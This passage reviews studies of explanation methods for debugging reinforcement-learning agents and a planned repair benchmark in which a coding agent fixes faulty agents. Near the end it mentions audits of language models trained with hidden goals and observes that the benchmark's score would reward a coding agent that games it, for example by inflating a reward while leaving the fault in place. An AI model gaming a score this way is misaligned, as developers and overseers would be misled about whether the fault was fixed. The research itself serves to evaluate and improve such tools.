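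Since both groups had the same videos and the same amount of practice, practice alone can't explain the rise to 90%. But the researchers chose a setting of the image generator specifically for the faulty agent, to make its changes easy to see, and this may have made the two agents easier to tell apart. The participants also knew that one agent had a faulty sensor and couldn't detect one of four things, whereas a developer with a poorly performing agent doesn't know whether the observations are at fault.

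All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those in the group whose answers did not improve. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it helps people find a fault.

### A reward fault that looks like bad driving

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in two components. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. One agent worked well. A second had an observation fault that let it see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. A third had a reward fault that set the penalty for dying in the river to 10,000 instead of 200.

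Reaching a lilypad gave a reward of 5,000. If we ignore the other rewards, trying to cross the river is worthwhile under the normal penalty when more than one attempt in 26 succeeds. Under the penalty of 10,000, more than two in three have to succeed. The third agent never reached a lilypad. It usually waited on the grass between the road and the river until it strayed in front of a car. Its starting value estimates were also lower than the other agents', which made it explore less, so the reward may not have been the only cause of this behaviour.

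The study used the answers of 77 people recruited online, who believed they were watching human players. Each person saw six of eleven types of video summary, and each summary showed all three agents. Some types showed the agents' best or worst moments, some showed their most common or rarest situations, and others mixed several kinds. Participants then said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, and how good it was. The study had no comparison group that answered without a summary or after watching complete games, so it can't show that summaries help, only how they compare with one another.

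No type of summary gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips of the worst moments made people underestimate the good agent. A mixture of common and rare situations did better. Scores ranged from 0, when people's answers about where an agent needed practice matched where it died, to 1, a complete mismatch. The mixture scored 0.01 for the good agent, 0.04 for the overcautious one and 0.44 for the one with the reward fault. Every other type of summary did worse for the agent with the reward fault, which people generally thought needed practice everywhere.

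The scoring shows how hard it is to define a correct answer. Sequeira and Gervasio treated the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. The reward fault was in the penalty for the river, but its symptom appeared on the road. The agent with this fault never died in the river because it never went in. A participant who identified the problem and said that the agent needed practice on the river would therefore have increased the mismatch, even though the researchers describe jumping onto the logs as the agent's greatest difficulty.

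### Naming the situation that triggers a fault

To identify a cause, a person has to rule out alternatives, and a fixed set of clips may not include the clips needed to do that. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can search for clips with ASQ-IT. They recruited 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

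The fault was a hidden switch between two policies. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. After a warm-up task with a different faulty agent, all participants watched the same two videos of this car and suggested what might trigger the crashes. They then used their assigned system to check their ideas and gave a final answer.

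| System | Exact trigger among the first ideas | Exact trigger as the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT (8 people) | 2 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) | 4 | 1 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group did better at first, even though they had seen no clips of this agent beyond the two videos that both groups watched. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the systems may have shaped people's ideas during the warm-up. HIGHLIGHTS users suggested triggers like those in the first task, while three ASQ-IT users proposed things that nobody had mentioned, such as the car's speed or its regret about an earlier action.

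With ASQ-IT, people could run something close to a controlled experiment. One participant suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either only in the second lane or in any lane. This participant searched for clips of the first situation, saw the car lose control, then searched for cases in other lanes and settled on the right answer. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one that was only partly right. One complained that even a hundred clips of the same behaviour wouldn't help to refute an idea. The ASQ-IT users also watched fewer clips during this stage, an average of 30 compared with 47 for the HIGHLIGHTS users.

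These results are suggestive at best. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as favourable to ASQ-IT as the 4 of 8 against 1 of 5 for the final answers would occur about 32% of the time, and a split at least as favourable to HIGHLIGHTS as the one for the first ideas would occur about 9% of the time. The scoring also changed between the two stages, because people could list several first ideas but only one final answer. The study found that people with fixed clips can start with better ideas and that searching helps to test them. Both findings could be true, and the researchers propose using HIGHLIGHTS first and ASQ-IT afterwards.

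Even a correct answer in this study identified only the situation in which the agent fails, such as "the second lane, above another car", and not the faulty component. In a real agent, the cause could be a reward for collisions in that position, an encoding that omits the other car, or training that never included the situation. RLExplorer's user study came closer to identifying a faulty component, but it tested warnings about the training process and marked the faulty lines in advance.

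### Why predicting an agent isn't enough

Many evaluations ask people to predict what an agent will do, on the theory that someone who understands it can predict it. Rachum and colleagues describe a set of measures for debugging that Gyevnar and Towers proposed in 2025. People would predict the agent's next action, its goal, its intermediate goals, or what it would do under a different policy, and researchers would record how long the predictions took.

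Such measures have an objective answer, unlike satisfaction ratings. But in the corridor with two treasures, someone who always predicted a step to the left would be right every time about each of the five faulty agents, without knowing anything about what caused the fault.

Predicting an agent's actions can also be too hard. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction task because an earlier study had found that people who used explanations to predict an agent's actions sometimes did worse than random guessing. Successful game-playing agents can behave in ways that make little sense to people, so a person might fail to predict an agent's actions but still recognise that it can't see its own ship.

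### Repairing Mario

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi let people repair an agent. They trained their Super Mario bot on the game's first level, then put it in a new level built to make it fail in three places. At the first of these, it ran into enemies when there were coins above it. At the second, it tried to jump on an enemy but hit a platform overhead and died. At the third, it jumped in circles endlessly near an enemy trapped beside a pipe.

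Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning took part, and all of them knew the game. They could question the bot about its actions and edit the answers. For example, a user could change the explanation so that the bot should jump to the right in order to kill an enemy behind it. The program then turned this into a repair:

1. It built a small practice level that matched the features the user had selected.
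2. It made the user's goal the only source of reward.
3. It started each attempt with the user's suggested action, and added more random actions whenever the bot failed.
4. After three successes, it calculated a new policy and used it in every state with the same features.

A repair took between 5 and 30 seconds to compute. On average, people needed 24.67 minutes to fix all three bugs, and 12 of the 13 got the bot to the end of the level. Eight made every change they wanted, including changes to the bot's style of play.

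No participants tried to repair the bot without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. People who know Super Mario can see that running into an enemy is a mistake and suggest a jump without asking the bot for its reasons. More than half the participants said the most useful part of the explanation was the fields for the best action and the goal, which they also used to enter corrections. Only one preferred the comparison that the system gives when a user asks why the bot did something.

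A successful repair also revealed little about the cause, because it changed the training level, the reward, the exploration and the bot's transition model (its learned estimate of what each action leads to) all at once. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi then trained eight new bots with modified reward functions, which took between three and seven hours. Two bots still had all three bugs, and the other six had only the first, running into enemies under coins. The researchers believe that an inaccurate transition model caused this bug and a wrong reward function caused the other two.

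By the repair definition, the results support locating the second and third bugs in the reward function. The evidence about the first bug is weaker. The rewards used in the failed attempts didn't fix it, but a different reward might have, and nobody tested a more accurate transition model on its own. The users' repairs show that the observation encoding contained enough information to avoid the bug, because they worked without changing the encoding. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that they need a better way to establish what causes a bug and why a repair works.

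### Repairing an agent with its own rules

A program can also use an explanation to repair an agent without retraining it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that uses rules extracted from the agent's behaviour as the explanation. LEGIBLE looks for situations in which the agent acts sensibly, then checks whether it acts the same way in equivalent situations.

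The program records the agent's decisions and searches for simple rules that describe them. In a Pac-Man maze, one rule was that the agent goes north if there is a pellet to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. Other rules describe what the agent avoids, such as trying to go north when a wall blocks the way.

A person then supplies relations between situations, for example that directions are interchangeable. If it is right to go north towards a pellet, it should also be right to go east towards a pellet to the east. Software testers use similar relations when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how changing the input should affect it. For example, nobody can fully define what a cat looks like, but a program that labels a photo as a cat should give it the same label when the photo is rotated.

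Finally, the program applies each new rule while the agent plays, forcing the actions the rule requires and blocking those it forbids. If the agent earns more reward with the rule, it had failed to learn in one situation what it already knew in a related one. The program keeps the useful rules as permanent corrections.

Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE on agents in six Pac-Man environments and five simulated highways, and report that it found weaknesses and increased the reward. Rachum and colleagues give the largest gain as 273%, in one of the highway environments. The maximum over many environments is weak evidence of the typical gain. The human's knowledge of the relations may also have contributed as much to these results as the extracted rules did.

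Suppose the far treasure in the corridor is always there, the agent always steps left, and a developer tells LEGIBLE that left and right are interchangeable. The rule "step left" becomes "step right", and enforcing it raises the undiscounted return from 1 to 10. The repair works equally well whether the cause is a discount factor of 0.3 or too little exploration, so the developer learns that the agent neglects the right-hand side but not why. If LEGIBLE measured the gain with clipped rewards, both treasures would count as 1 and the measured gain from this correct repair would be zero. LEGIBLE evaluates its rules with the reward function, so it can't correct an agent whose reward function is wrong.

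### A benchmark that scores repairs

The studies used different faults, games and participants, so their results can't show which explanation method is best. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare methods directly with a repair benchmark called EvalXRL. The programmer would be a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It could read the source code, run experiments and retrain the broken agent. In some runs it would also have an explanation method, which it could use repeatedly as it revised its diagnosis.

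The planned faults include clipped rewards and a low discount factor, as in the corridor, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high in a simulated data centre. Some have no mistake in the code at all, such as a cooling agent trained on summer weather and then used in winter. A separate copy of the environment, which the coding agent can't change, would measure the repaired agent's performance $P_{\text{post}}$ and convert it into a repair score:

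$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance before the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of an agent trained without the fault. If the broken agent scores 20, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair score is 60/80 = 0.75. If a coding agent without an explanation method reaches 0.60 on the same fault, the method gets credit for the difference of 0.15.

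One control gives the coding agent no explanation method, and the other gives it a plain description of the fault. If the agent reached 0.90 with that description, the missing 0.10 would reflect the difficulty of making the repair once the fault is known. An explanation method could then normally add at most 0.30 to the 0.60 reached without one.

The Mario study had neither control, so researchers could not separate the value of the explanations from people's own knowledge of the game or from the convenience of the repair system.

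### Three predictions

Rachum and colleagues present a design and three hypotheses, with no results yet. They plan to report a pilot in a follow-up paper.

They first predict that different methods will help with different faults. Suppose reward decomposition adds 0.30 for clipped rewards and nothing for the faulty temperature sensor, while saliency maps do the opposite. Both methods would add 0.15 on average, but a developer who knew only the averages could not tell which to choose for a particular fault.

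Their second prediction is that even a coding agent that knows the fault won't always repair it perfectly. They allow that a method could beat this control, because a good explanation might contain details about how to fix the faulty agent that a short description leaves out.

The third and most surprising prediction is that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. An explanation can be accurate but irrelevant to the cause. In the corridor, a saliency map would correctly show that the far treasure has no influence on a faulty agent. A coding agent might conclude that the network can't see far enough, enlarge it, and spend its remaining time retraining, without fixing the actual fault, which is that the program clips the rewards. To detect such harm, the researchers will also report scores without the lower limit. If a repair reduced performance from 20 to 12, the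 ordinary score would be 0, the same as for no repair, but the score without the limit would be −0.10.

Research on auditing language models gives some reason to doubt that good tools automatically help. In these audits, a person or an agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal or flaw. According to Rachum and colleagues, the 2026 benchmark AuditBench found that tools that performed well on their own often failed to help an agent during an investigation. Pando, another benchmark from the same year, found that most methods for examining a model's internals did no better than questioning the model with the same budget.

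Results for coding agents that fix ordinary software are mixed too. In one study that Rachum and colleagues cite, access to a debugger improved repairs. In another, giving the model a full record of what a program did helped in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. The runs without an explanation method are therefore essential, although none of these results shows that explanations make repairs worse.

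### What a repair score would leave out

The planned faults are artificial, and because researchers choose them, they may resemble the faults that explanation methods already handle well. Real systems also fail because of corrupted data or different software versions in training and use, and the benchmark mostly doesn't cover these causes. Real bug reports would be more representative, but each one tends to depend on details of its project.

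A coding agent can also read the source code, where a discount factor of 0.3 is a single visible number. If it repairs most agents without an explanation and scores 0.95, an explanation can add at most 0.05. The model may also remember similar bugs from its training data. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this by asking the model to identify a fault from a description before it sees the environment, and by testing unfamiliar combinations of faults.

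Detecting small differences between methods will take many runs. The researchers plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method. If repair scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, six runs with a method and six without would reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 or more. Detecting the difference of 0.15 in the earlier example would take about 28 runs with the method and 28 without.

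A language model may also make good use of a long table of numbers that a developer would skip, and poor use of a video that a developer would understand at once. The researchers suggest comparing the model's judgements with those of about 12 people who have software experience. Until that is done, they regard the benchmark as a way to filter methods, not a replacement for human studies. A method's score will also depend on its documentation and examples, so a clearer manual could raise the score without any change to the method.

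Because the benchmark scores only the repaired agent's performance, it rewards repairs that leave the original fault in place. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.3, for example, raising the far treasure to 412 during training would earn a perfect score. When the researchers read the records of a session, they may note whether the coding agent identified the cause, but this won't affect the score.
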